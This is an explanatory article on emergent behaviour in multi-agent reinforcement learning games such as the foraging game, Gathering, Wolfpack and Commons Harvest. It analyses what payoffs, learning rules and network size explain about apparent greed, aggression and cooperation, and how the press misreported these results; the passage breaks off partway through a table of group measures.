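# Emergent behaviour in multi-agent reinforcement learning games and what it shows about motives

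## Learning agents, rewards and emergent behaviour

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. It combines two older fields: reinforcement learning, which provides methods for improving a program's choices using a numerical score, and game theory, which models situations where one party's result depends on what the others do. Engineers have used the combination to play backgammon, Go and poker, and have tried it on warehouse robots, road traffic and electronic markets.

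Some researchers use multi-agent reinforcement learning to see what social patterns appear when every member of a small population follows the same learning rule. Agents in these studies have attacked rivals, built shelters and kept prices high, although no one programmed them to. Observers often describe this behaviour with words like greed, deception or altruism. Whether the experiments justify such words depends a good deal on how the agents learn.

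### A foraging game for two

An agent is a program that observes a game, chooses actions and, in training, changes its choices according to the reward it receives. "Chooses" means only that the program outputs one of several possible actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents in nearly the same way for systems built on language models, so the same terms apply to more recent experiments.

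Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, work through a game small enough to follow by hand. Two agents start in the top corners of an 11 by 11 grid, with a light item and a heavy item near the centre. Either agent can collect the light item without help, but they can collect the heavy item only if both stand next to it and try in the same step. Each agent observes the whole grid, including where both agents are and which items remain. At each step, it can move in one of four directions, try to collect an item, or do nothing.

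The reward is a number that each agent receives after every step, according to the designer's rule. Here an agent gets 1/3 for picking up the light item, each agent gets 1/3 when the heavy item is picked up, and everything else gives zero. Gureckis Lab's *intro to rl* compares a reward to a school grade, because a student who sees only the grade knows how good the work was but not which answers to change. The agent has to find out which actions to change by trying different ones.

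What changes during training is the policy, the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. In this example the policy rests on a table. For each state *s* and action *a* the table holds an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes *a* in *s*. All entries start at zero. After every step the agent corrects one of them:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ · max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*) ]

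Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new state, and the "max" term is the highest estimate for any action *a*′ in that state. The learning rate α, here 0.01, sets the size of the correction. The first time an agent collects the light item, the entry for that action rises from 0 to about 0.0033. When the agent next steps into the same position, the entry for that step also rises, by about 0.00003, although the step earned nothing. Over many episodes, or complete plays of the game, value spreads backwards from the item to the corner where the agent began. At first the agent acts entirely at random. Over the first 80,000 steps the share of random actions falls to 5 percent, and the rest of the time the agent takes the action with the highest entry.

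The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1/3 on the thirteenth step is worth about 0.30 at the start of the game, and the same reward on the fiftieth and last step about 0.20. An agent therefore gains by earning the reward sooner, even though the reward rule has no term for speed. One can also read a γ of 0.99 as a 1 percent chance that the game stops after each step. Under both readings, γ is part of the objective that the designer sets.

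After training, the agent from the right-hand corner walks straight to the heavy item and waits. The other agent picks up the light item on its way to join the first, and the two finish in 13 steps. The first agent waits because waiting beside the heavy item has a higher entry in the table than walking off, though someone watching might well call it patient or trusting.

### The Markov game

The general model behind such examples is the Markov game, also known as the stochastic game. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, as Farina (2024) notes in *Topics in Multiagent Learning*, to extend the standard model of a single decision-maker to several. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use a version for two players who may each see only part of the world. It consists of:

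- a set of states *S*, each a full description of the game at one moment;
- an observation function *O*(*s*, *i*), which gives what player *i* sees in state *s*;
- two sets of actions, *A*₁ and *A*₂;
- a transition function *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*₁, *a*₂), the probability of each next state given the present state and both actions;
- one reward function per player, *r*₁(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂) and *r*₂(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂).

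"Markov" refers to the transition function: the next state depends on the present state and actions, and not on how the game got there. Each player has a policy π, which turns its observations into probabilities over its actions. Player *i*'s long-term payoff from a starting state *s*₀ is the discounted sum of its rewards, averaged over all the chance involved:

V*ᵢ*(*s*₀) = E [ *rᵢ*(step 0) + γ *rᵢ*(step 1) + γ² *rᵢ*(step 2) + … ]

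Player 1's reward and the state transitions both depend on player 2's action, so player 1's best policy generally depends on player 2's policy, π₂. Separate reward functions also let the designer make the players' interests fully opposed, identical, or a mix of the two.

### Learning beside another learner

The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning. Each agent runs a single-agent method on its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. In the foraging game, this was faster than training a single controller for both agents, because each learner had six actions to explore in each state, while the controller had 36 combinations.

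The price is an environment that keeps changing. From agent 1's side, the probability of reaching a next state is

P₁(*s*′ | *s*, *a*₁) = Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*₁, *a*₂) · π₂(*a*₂ | *s*), summed over agent 2's actions *a*₂.

The rules *T* stay fixed, but π₂ is still learning. Suppose both agents stand beside the heavy item and agent 1 tries to collect it. Early in training, agent 2 acts at random, so the attempt succeeds one time in six. Late in training, agent 2 collects about 96 percent of the time, so the same action in the same state almost always succeeds. Albrecht and colleagues describe the result as a moving target, because each agent adapts to the others, which adapt in turn, and learning can cycle or fail to settle. The usual mathematical guarantees for a single learner no longer apply.

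How much this matters in practice varies. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) trained groups of agents to reach one shared goal on grids between 8 and 32 squares wide, at several levels of crowding. On small, sparse grids, all the agents tended to arrive. On crowded grids they jammed, and in between, coordination repeatedly formed and broke down. Yamaguchi attributes the breakdown to drift in the probabilities P just described. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Yamaguchi inferred the drift from the spread of the agents' prediction errors, and the "fully independent" learners shared one neural network and one store of past experience. The instability vanished when Yamaguchi removed the labels that told agents apart, which Yamaguchi takes as confirmation. But identical agents still change their common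 policy as they train, so nothing in the formula implies that the drift should disappear.

In self-play, agents learn by playing against copies or earlier versions of themselves. When a policy learns to exploit a weakness in its own play, it also faces that exploit as the opponent, so training can remove the weakness. Pooling the experience of all the copies speeds up learning, but the players need interchangeable roles. Albrecht and colleagues point out that some authors use "self-play" whenever all agents run the same algorithm, which would include most independent learning. The narrower meaning is more useful for interpreting behaviour, because a policy trained only against itself may owe its success to habits that other agents don't share.

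### What "not explicitly programmed" means

A designer fixes the rules of the game, what each agent can observe, the available actions, the reward, the discount factor and the learning algorithm. Training produces the policy. The claim that nobody programmed a behaviour is therefore only about the policy. It means that no one wrote an instruction to act that way in that situation. The designer may still have done a lot to make the behaviour possible.

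In Gathering, the apple-collecting game that Leibo and colleagues built, an apple is worth 1. One of the eight actions fires a beam, and a player hit twice disappears from the game for a while, but hitting a rival earns nothing. The designers supplied the beam and its effect, and left open whether and when an agent would fire it. Neither these attacks nor the division of labour in the foraging game was programmed, but the designers supplied less in the foraging game, where no single action amounts to dividing the work.

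The learning algorithm also affects which behaviour emerges. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. Hunting hare gives 3 if the other hunts stag and 2 if the other also hunts hare. The payoffs allow the agents to settle on either stag or hare, but early in training the partner acts at random, so stag brings 2 on average and hare 2.5. Independent learners can therefore come to prefer hare, and each one that does so lowers its partner's expected reward for hunting stag. They may end up with 2 each instead of 4.

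Writers usually call such behaviour "emergent". In the weak sense, a pattern is emergent if the designer did not specify it but someone who knows the rewards, rules and learning method can explain it afterwards. The division of labour in the foraging game is emergent in this sense. In a looser sense, a pattern is emergent if it surprised the observer. Surprise depends on the observer, so a game theorist and a newcomer can agree on what the agents did in a run but disagree on whether it was surprising.

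Philosophers also use a much stronger notion of emergence. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) cites a definition by Ted Honderich on which an emergent property can neither be predicted from the parts of a system nor reduced to them. Explaining the foraging game doesn't require this notion, because the two tables and the rules account for every move.

"Emergent" can also refer to the behaviour of a group or of a single agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reserves the word for behaviour that a group shows but none of its members shows alone, and distinguishes this from skills, such as tool use, that a single agent learns around other agents. In its example, the goal of building a mound may predict a termite colony's behaviour very well, yet be unreasonable to ascribe to any one termite. Likewise, a motive that seems to fit a group of agents may not fit any of them.

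### One doorway, four descriptions

Leibo and colleagues mention that an agent might have to learn to block a rival's passage. In a hypothetical example, a wall with a doorway one square wide divides a grid in two, and an apple regrows just inside the doorway. Agent 1 stands in the doorway and collects the apple each time it regrows, while agent 2 is stuck outside.

A description of the agents' behaviour is that agent 1 occupies the doorway square for most of the episode and agent 2 collects no apples, which anyone with a recording can check. A description in terms of reward is that agent 1 received 1 per apple during training and nothing for obstructing anyone, which can be verified from the designer's code.

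A goal is harder to establish. It is the outcome a policy steers towards even when circumstances change, and the recording fits at least three: staying near the apple, keeping agent 2 out, or standing on that square. Telling them apart requires changing the game. If the apple moves to a far corner of the room and agent 1 follows it, leaving the door open, the goal seems to be staying near the apple. If agent 1 guards the door only when agent 2 is present, the goal seems to be keeping agent 2 out. If agent 1 stays on the same square through both changes, it has probably learned little more than a location.

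Textbooks often treat reward and goal as the same thing. Albrecht and colleagues write that reward functions define the agents' goals, which is convenient when the problem is how to train them. But *r* appears only in the rule that updates the table. The finished policy depends on the table and doesn't use the reward, so it takes experiments to find out what the policy steers towards in a new situation. We also can't confidently infer the reward function from behaviour, because many different reward functions are compatible with the same behaviour.

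A motive is an internal reason meant to explain an action. Someone might propose that agent 1 blocks the door out of greed, spite, or fear that agent 2 would take the apple. All three motives could lead to the same goal, "keep agent 2 out", so identifying the motive takes more evidence than identifying the goal, ideally evidence about what happens inside the network. On one philosophical view, the intentional stance, an explanation by motive only needs to predict behaviour well. Averaging rewards over a random partner's choices can produce the same decision as mistrust, as it does for the hare hunters above.

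Many of the games in this literature are social dilemmas, in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone acts that way. For example, two crews fishing the same lake each earn more by catching more, but if both do, the fish run out.

Researchers call selfish behaviour defection, and they use "greed" and "fear" as technical names for two features of the payoffs that can make it attractive. Leibo and colleagues describe agents as defecting out of greed or fear in this sense, but they grant that their simple learners have no internal variables that correspond directly to the factors psychologists study in people. "Greed" here is a property of the game, and one can identify it from the payoffs before any agent has learned anything.

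## Aggression under scarcity in Gathering and Wolfpack

In February 2017, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an experiment that some newspapers took as evidence of greedy or aggressive machines. Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents in two games, Gathering and Wolfpack, and varied the conditions to see when the agents learned to attack a rival or hunt with a partner. They studied what social effects emerge when each agent follows a given learning rule, not how an agent ought to play.

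### Gathering

In Gathering, two agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove a rival without earning the shooter anything. Apples grow back and removed players return after a set number of steps, and the researchers varied both delays. Slow regrowth makes food scarce, and a long removal makes a hit more serious.

Each game lasts 1,000 steps. At every step, an agent receives a colour image of the area around it, 16 squares deep and 21 wide. The agent appears blue and its opponent red. It then moves in one of four directions, turns left or right, fires, or stands still.

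A table like the one in the foraging game would need a row for every possible picture, so each agent used a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in the picture and estimates Q for each of the eight actions. The default network was tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 units. Training reduced the error in the square brackets of the earlier update rule, using random samples from the agent's latest 100,000 steps. The two agents learned independently.

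After 40 million training steps, Leibo and colleagues counted how often the agents fired, relative to the time both were in play. Agents trained with slow-growing apples and long removals fired more often than agents trained with plentiful apples or short removals. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed the rate of fire, it nearly always raised it. The count includes shots that miss, so it is only a rough measure of harm.

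### When an attack pays

Leibo and colleagues say that the only possible motive for firing at the rival is competition over the apples. A rough calculation shows how much that competition alone can explain. The numbers are illustrative, except for the removal time of 25 steps, which Gallego used in a later version of the game in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026).

Suppose 0.2 apples grow per step, two agents share them equally, and each could collect up to 0.3 a step. Each agent then gets 0.1. If one removes the other, the remaining agent gets all 0.2, gaining 2.5 extra apples over 25 steps. Suppose also that chasing and aiming take 10 steps, during which the attacker collects nothing. The attacker misses out on 1 apple in that time, so it ends up 1.5 apples better off.

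If 0.8 apples grow per step instead, each agent collects its maximum of 0.3 per step whether or not the other is there. Removing the rival gains an agent nothing, and 10 steps of aiming would mean collecting 3 fewer apples.

With *a* apples growing per step, a collecting limit of *c*, a removal of *n* steps and an aiming time of *k* steps, the attacker's net gain is

*n* · [min(*c*, *a*) − min(*c*, *a*/2)] − *k* · min(*c*, *a*/2).

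With the other numbers as above, this falls to zero at about 0.43 apples per step. Removal time also matters. At 0.2 apples per step, a removal of only 5 steps gains the attacker 0.5 apples but still loses it 1, so the attack is a net loss. Both effects match the direction that Leibo and colleagues observed, and the formula contains no term for greed, hostility or fear. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), a study of agents that learn to punish each other for breaking rules, lists similar factors. Whether a reward-maximising agent punishes depends on what else it could do with the time, how skilled it is at punishing, and what reward follows.

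The agents learn to shoot without doing this calculation. As in the foraging game, value spreads backwards from rewards to earlier actions, so the apples an agent collects after a hit raise the estimated value of the shots that led to them.

### Greed and fear as payoffs

The calculation ignores the possibility that the rival fires too. Game theorists handle this with a table of four payoffs for two players who each either cooperate or defect. *R*, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate, and *P*, the punishment, to each when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T*, the temptation, and the cooperator gets *S*, the sucker's payoff. Leibo and colleagues use a standard definition on which the game is a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

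1. *R* > *P*: cooperating together beats defecting together.
2. *R* > *S*: cooperating together beats being the only cooperator.
3. 2*R* > *T* + *S*: the players can't do better by taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. *T* > *R*, which is greed, or *P* > *S*, which is fear, or both.

Their paper gives three classic examples, all of which meet the first three conditions.

| Game | *R* | *P* | *S* | *T* | Greed: *T* − *R* | Fear: *P* − *S* |
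|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

In Chicken, a player does better by defecting if the other cooperates, but by cooperating if the other defects, which earns 1 instead of 0. In this version of the Stag Hunt, a player who could count on the partner would cooperate and earn 4 rather than 3. The only reason to defect is the risk of getting 0 instead of 1 if the partner defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does, so greed and fear are both reasons to defect.

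The apple example fits the same scheme. Suppose 35 steps, 10 for aiming and 25 for the removal, with 0.2 apples per step. If both agents stay peaceful, each collects 3.5, which is *R*. A lone attacker collects 5, which is *T*. Its target gets 1, which is *S*, if it keeps collecting 0.1 per step until the hit. If both attack and each is equally likely to hit first, each gets 2.5 on average, which is *P*. Greed and fear are both 1.5, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At 0.8 apples per step, the payoffs become *R* = 10.5, *T* = 7.5, *S* = 3 and *P* = 3.75. Greed falls to −3, while fear is still positive at 0.75. On these assumptions, plentiful apples turn the game into a Stag Hunt, where peace is the best reply to peace but an agent facing an attacker still gains a little by attacking.

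The everyday words come from games between people. *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* notes that the classical dilemmas name each strategy as human players would describe their behaviour. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, states that it uses both words only for payoff differences, not for any thought or emotion. Leibo and colleagues were less careful and wrote of "the greed motivation", though they meant the quantity *T* − *R*.

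Later work has extended the test. For games with more than two players, researchers draw a Schelling diagram, which shows how each player's payoffs for cooperating and defecting depend on the others' choices. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) uses these diagrams to check four games. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) restates the conditions for unequal players, so that each must prefer mutual cooperation based on its own payoffs.

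The conditions show whether a game is a social dilemma, but not how strong the pull towards defection is. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) measures that pull by the largest share of their own rewards that players can keep while still resolving the dilemma, with the rest passed on to the other players. For the Prisoner's Dilemma in the table, the share is three quarters. Exploiting a cooperator then brings 4 × 0.75 = 3, the same as cooperating. The exploited player receives 4 × 0.25 = 1, the same as under mutual defection, so greed and fear are both zero. A lower share would mean that players had to give up more of their rewards to resolve the dilemma.

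### Estimating payoffs from trained policies

In a payoff table, a player defects with a single move, but an agent in Gathering walks, turns and fires over hundreds of steps, and one shot hardly makes it a defector. Leibo and colleagues therefore label whole policies as cooperating or defecting. They define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with two separate sets of policies, one of each kind, whose long-term payoffs from some state of the game satisfy the four conditions for a social dilemma.

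The paper formally proposes sorting policies into cooperating and defecting sets by measuring a behaviour, such as the rate of beam use, and setting two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperating, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between belong to neither set. In the experiment, however, the researchers sorted policies by training conditions. Their cooperators had trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and their defectors with scarce apples and long removals. The two groups differed in how often they fired the beam.

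The researchers then estimated the payoffs by matching the trained policies against each other:

1. For each player, draw one cooperator and one defector at random from the two sets.
2. Fix a regrowth time for apples and a removal time for players.
3. Let the drawn policies play in each combination: two cooperators, two defectors, and one of each both ways round.
4. Enter the rewards from each episode in the matching cell of the table.
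5. Repeat with fresh draws until the average in each cell settles, and read off *R*, *P*, *S* and *T*.

They repeated this for every combination of regrowth and removal times they tested and called each result an empirical payoff matrix. Most of the Gathering settings that met the four conditions were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The paper explains the fear part by noting that two defectors tend to remove each other in turn, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A cooperator that faces a defector never gets that time, so *S* is lower than *P*.

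The procedure limits what "greed" can mean here. The matrix shows what a player would earn if it picked one of two ready-made policies before the game began, but no agent faced that choice. During training an agent chose among eight actions, and the researchers attached the labels later. The values also depend on which policies they put in the sets. If they had included a peaceful policy that was good at dodging the beam, it would have earned more against a defector. *S* would then have risen, and the fear in some settings might have disappeared without any change to the rules.

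*OpenSocialJax* (2026), a set of test games for language-model agents, also needs cooperators and defectors to show that its games are social dilemmas. It creates them by instructing the model GPT-6-Luna to play one of two roles. The cooperator's role includes caring about the whole group, and the defector's role is to care only about its own score. This is a reasonable way to fill in the payoffs, but because the researchers wrote the selfish aim into the instructions, the resulting diagrams can't show what the model would have pursued without a role.

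### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance, the capture radius, receives a reward. Each wolf's reward is higher if both are inside the radius. Leibo and colleagues justify the bonus by saying that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, while two wolves can defend it. The game they describe has no scavengers, only the difference in reward.

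The researchers trained wolves with different group bonuses and capture radii and recorded the average number of wolves present at a capture. A larger bonus and a larger radius both led to more joint captures. The effect of the bonus is easier to interpret, because a larger radius could produce some of the increase by counting more captures as joint even if the wolves moved in the same way.

The wolves learned to cooperate in two ways. In some runs they found each other first, then moved towards the prey together. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited nearby until its partner arrived. The waiting wolf resembles the agent that stood beside the heavy item in the foraging game, and calling it patient or trusting requires the same caution.

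For the Wolfpack payoff matrices, the researchers used agents trained with a large radius and bonus as cooperators, and agents trained with a small radius and bonus as defectors. Wolfpack produced all three classic games, depending on the setting. Some settings were Prisoner's Dilemmas, as in Gathering, so by their payoffs alone the two games could count as the same kind of situation. But changing the agents themselves had quite different effects in the two games.

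### Discounting, stored experience and network size

In a third experiment, Leibo and colleagues kept the rules and changed the learners, starting with the discount factor γ. In both games, agents that gave more weight to the future defected more readily, although people often associate foresight with cooperation. In Gathering, this is because an attacker gives up apples while aiming and gains them only later. With γ at 0.99, the agent in the earlier example gives up 0.96 apples, in discounted terms, during its 10 steps of aiming and gains 2.01 during its 25 steps alone. With γ at 0.9, it gives up 0.65 and gains only 0.32, so the attack leaves it worse off. Where apples were very abundant, even agents with a high γ did not learn to attack.

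Storing more experience had the opposite effect. Agents that learned from a store of a million steps instead of 100,000 defected less in both games. The paper's explanation is that the extra experience of the other agent's policy helps more with dodging than with aiming in Gathering, and gives the wolves more chance to learn how to coordinate in Wolfpack.

Larger networks led to more attacks in Gathering but more cooperation in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to larger networks being better at learning the harder policy in each game. In Gathering, that policy is attacking, because an agent has to line up a beam with a moving target, whereas it can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival. In Wolfpack, it is hunting together, because each wolf has to take account of the other.

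This explanation is sensible and fits both results, but the researchers proposed it after seeing those results and compared only two network sizes. A direct test would make aiming easy, for instance with a much wider beam. If the small networks attack less because aiming is difficult, they should then attack about as often as the large ones. If the gap stayed the same, something else about network size would have to explain it.

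The reversal is the paper's main argument for using sequential games. The same change in the learners can have opposite effects in two situations with the same payoff table, because the table doesn't include how hard each policy is to learn. The reversal also shows that bigger networks are not always more aggressive.

The third experiment was partly a response to factors that psychologists have proposed to explain why some people cooperate more than others, including concern for future consequences, trust, emotion and regard for other people. Leibo and colleagues grant that their agents have no internal variables that directly match these factors. The closest match is the discount factor, which the experimenter sets as a constant. Some neuroscientists and psychologists treat this kind of learning as a candidate theory of how animals form habits, so Leibo and colleagues take the model to address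 only whatever part of cooperation arises "by habit" rather than from conscious deliberation.

### The headlines

Much of the press coverage was about the agents' character. TechRadar's *Google's latest AI tests show computers are just as selfish as humans* compared the agents with people, which the experiment could not support because no people played the games. HuffPost UK's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* referred to the "psychology" of selfish machines. A column in The Washington Times (2018) discussed the apple game and then warned of machinery "going nuts on the humans".

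An agent trained among scarce apples would fire in a suitable position whether it had collected fifty apples or none, because it had no apparent way of telling who was ahead. Each agent saw only the squares around it, and the paper mentions no score display. Leibo told Bloomberg, in a story that appeared on TechCentral as *When our robot overlords arrive, will they decide to kill us*, that the agents had no short-term memory and so could not infer anything about each other's intentions. Without that memory, they could not keep count of apples either. ScienceAlert nevertheless reported that the system turns aggressive when it "feels like it's about to lose", and IBTimes UK's *Google's DeepMind tests AI vs AI to see if they become 'aggressive'* gave nearly the same account.

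Several reports, including ScienceAlert's and Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation*, also wrongly described the agents as starting out peaceful and turning on each other as the apples ran out. The apples in Gathering grow back, and the study compared agents trained under different regrowth times. No pair of agents had to notice a shortage and change its behaviour. The mistake matters for judging motives because a sudden change in behaviour when food runs short looks much more like a decision than a difference between two training runs does.

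HuffPost UK, ScienceAlert and The Washington Times all ran the quotation that did the most to promote the greed story, presenting it as a remark by Leibo to the magazine Wired. It ends with a sentence about the temptation to remove a rival and collect all the apples. That sentence comes from the paper, where it follows the finding that most of the dilemmas in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas and explains in words why *T* exceeds *R*. Without the payoffs around it, the sentence sounds like a scientist describing what the agents felt. The journalists are only partly to blame, since it begins with the words "The greed motivation".

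*Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's account by Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), describes a difference of degree, with large networks attacking more than small ones at every level of scarcity. ScienceAlert went further and wrote that greed and aggression set in only once the researchers tried more complex networks.

Some coverage was better. Engadget and Bloomberg both explained that aiming is hard to learn, although TechCentral ran the Bloomberg story under a headline about robot overlords. Fortune gave its article a neutral headline, *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate* (Morris, 2017). A later IFLScience article discussed the "highly aggressive" reports and stressed that the outcome depended on the conditions.

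### "Nothing at all", or too obvious to report

Other commentators thought the experiment deserved no headlines. Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, wrote that we learn "nothing at all" from it. He argued that a program will naturally fire at its opponents if the game allows it, because it has no conscience to stop it and no reason to work out a moral rule for itself. He said that anyone who doesn't want agents to shoot should leave the gun out of the game.

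Loukides is right that the designers chose to include the beam, and that firing it is no evidence of malice. But that doesn't explain why some agents in Gathering used the beam much less than others, when all of them had it. The point is clearer in Gallego's later version of the game, where a language model writes a program that controls ten players, receives the program's score, and revises it. When the model was given measures such as equality alongside the average reward, it wrote programs that divided the apples by territory and never attacked, although the beam was available. When it was given only the average reward, its programs included elaborate combat routines that wasted actions. All ten players ran the same program and the model was instructed to raise the average, so one player's gain from removing another was no gain to the program as a whole. We can conclude very little from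 the presence of a weapon until we know whose reward the training or revision is meant to increase.

Loukides also infers that a computer would shoot only as part of an efficient strategy for winning, never from reflex, fear or fun, and the experiment does bear on this claim. Fear and fun do seem unnecessary to explain the shooting, but a network without memory that maps the current picture straight to an action works rather like a reflex. Leibo and colleagues' comparison with habit also fits a learned reflex better than a strategy for winning.

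REINS, a research project at Utrecht University, made the opposite complaint in its post *Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma*. It was surprised that the researchers were surprised. It argued that whether cooperation pays obviously depends on the game, and that more sophisticated strategies bring out the difference more clearly. It also warned against crediting the agents with compassion or morality, since all we can say is that the system "optimises a function".

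The warning is sound, but the claim that the result was obvious is harder to accept, because the post gets the result backwards. It says greater complexity led to more cooperation in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. This may be a slip, but it shows that "it depends on the game" is not enough to predict the direction of the effect. That requires working out which policy is harder to learn in each game, which is what the paper added.

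Payne (2017), in *Opening salvo fired in coming war with machines*, accepted that the agents had cooperated and fought but denied that they did so for human reasons. In his view, human cooperation grew out of long conflict between groups, which favoured empathy, loyalty to one's own side and skill at guessing what others believe. Gathering has no such conflict between groups. Payne still expected groups of AI systems to face some of the same problems as humans, such as scarce resources and the need to anticipate others. Similar problems can produce similar behaviour even when motives differ, so similar behaviour is weak evidence of a shared motive.

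### What a simple model can explain

*Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) describes a distinction from the philosophy of science between how-actually explanations, which show how something comes about in the real world, and how-possibly explanations, which give a mechanism that could produce it. Gathering offers a how-possibly explanation of attacks. Independent learners that are rewarded for apples and have a beam that removes rivals can learn to attack without any reward for harm.

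*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) discusses what we can learn from models too simple to represent real causes. If a model shows a credible case in which an outcome occurs without some supposed requirement, we should be less confident that the requirement is necessary. In Thomas Schelling's well-known model of segregation, for example, residents who would accept a mixed neighbourhood, but move if too few neighbours are like them, end up in separate areas. The model counts against the belief that segregation needs strong prejudice, but it doesn't show that prejudice was absent from any actual city. Similarly, Gathering counts against the belief that agents must have a hostile or greedy drive before they attack each other, but it doesn't show why any particular person, animal or more capable AI system attacks.

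*Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* also requires a satisfactory explanation to predict what would happen if the setting changed. The explanation of Gathering does this reasonably well, which is the best answer to the charge that the experiment is uninformative. It predicts less shooting when apples regrow faster and when removals get shorter, and the researchers observed both. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences, notes that toy models can show how a change in quantity becomes a change in kind. In the illustrative calculation, such a change occurs at 0.43 apples per step, where attacking stops being worthwhile. The survey also recommends comparing several models to rule out rival hypotheses, and the comparison with Wolfpack rules out the hypothesis that larger networks are simply more aggressive.

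The mechanism may not matter outside the game. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* cautions that a mechanism that produces a result in a simple model may not produce it once other effects are present. Several plausible additions could reduce the shooting in Gathering. Agents with memory might retaliate against known attackers, agents able to leave might avoid them, and adding a fairness term to the reward would change the payoffs directly.

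In DeepMind's more ambitious public summary, Leibo and colleagues suggest that trained agents approximate *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational and self-interested person of economic theory, and that such models could help to test policies for the economy, traffic or the environment. Their results do not fit this comparison well. *Homo economicus* would attack whenever doing so increased its reward, however hard it was to aim. The small networks attacked less than the large ones in the same game because, according to the paper, they had not learned how.

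## Fairness terms and unfamiliar partners in Commons Harvest

Apples in Commons Harvest regrow faster when more are left nearby, unlike those in Gathering, which grow back after a set delay whatever the agents do. A patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the next episode. An agent that holds back can therefore help the whole group later, which makes the game an obvious place to look for cooperative motives. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) adapted the game from ones that social scientists had run with human players, to model fisheries, pastures and other shared resources.

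### A commons that can run out

An apple again brings a reward of 1. In the 2017 version, the chance that an empty spot grows an apple each step depends on how many apples lie within two squares of it. The chance is zero with no apples nearby, 1 percent with one or two, 5 percent with three or four, and 10 percent with five or more. On average, a spot with five apples around it refills in about 10 steps, and a spot with one takes about 100.

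An agent alone on the map hurts only itself by taking the last apple in a patch, and a single agent did learn to harvest nearly optimally. In a group, any apple that one agent leaves may go to another. The agents also have a beam like the one in Gathering, but here a single hit removes the target for 25 steps.

Perolat and colleagues trained groups of independent learners with small networks like those in Gathering. The groups went through three phases:

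1. **Naivety**, up to about episode 900. The agents at first wander at random and eat what they find, so apples stay plentiful. They learn to head for dense areas and, finding no benefit in the beam, stop using it.
2. **Tragedy**, from about episode 900 to 1,500. The agents now harvest so quickly that the apples can't recover. At the low point nothing is left by about step 500, and the group collects less than half of what it collected when it acted at random.
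3. **Maturity**, from about episode 1,500. When apples are scarce, agents discover that removing a rival leaves more for themselves, and they gradually come to do it when apples are less scarce too. The total harvest climbs back to slightly above its original level.

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to the beam, which removes agents and so leaves fewer eating at any moment. When they disabled the beam, the final policies were much less sustainable. The recovery could otherwise be mistaken for a group learning to conserve its food.

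In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could fire the beam. That agent learned to keep the others out of one part of the map, harvested there without exhausting the apples, and collected more than any other agent. The others generally ate all the apples on the rest of the map. The agent with the beam had the same incentive to spare its apples as an agent playing alone, because no other agent could take what it left.

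### Four measures of a group

An agent's own reward tells us little about how its group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues introduced four group measures. Let *N* be the number of agents, *T* the number of steps in an episode, and *Rᵢ* agent *i*'s total reward over the episode. Each measure is an average over episodes of the following quantity:

- Total reward, which the paper also calls efficiency: U = Σ *Rᵢ* / *T*
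- Equality: E = 1 − Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* |*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*| / (2*N* · Σ *Rᵢ*)
- Sustainability: S = Σ *tᵢ* / *N*, where *tᵢ* is the average step at which agent *i* receives a reward
- Peace: P = (*N* · *T* − steps that agents spend removed) / *T*

Peace is the average number of agents in play. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, also divide this number by *N*, which turns it into a share between 0 and 1.

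Suppose four agents play for 100 steps. One guards a rich patch with its beam and collects 70 apples, while the other three collect 10 each and spend half the game removed. All four collect at a steady pace. In a second population, the agents never fire, and each collects 10 apples in the first 20 steps, leaving the map empty.

| | Guarded patch | Quick harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward, U | 1.0 | 0.4 |
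| Equality, E | 0.55 | 1 |
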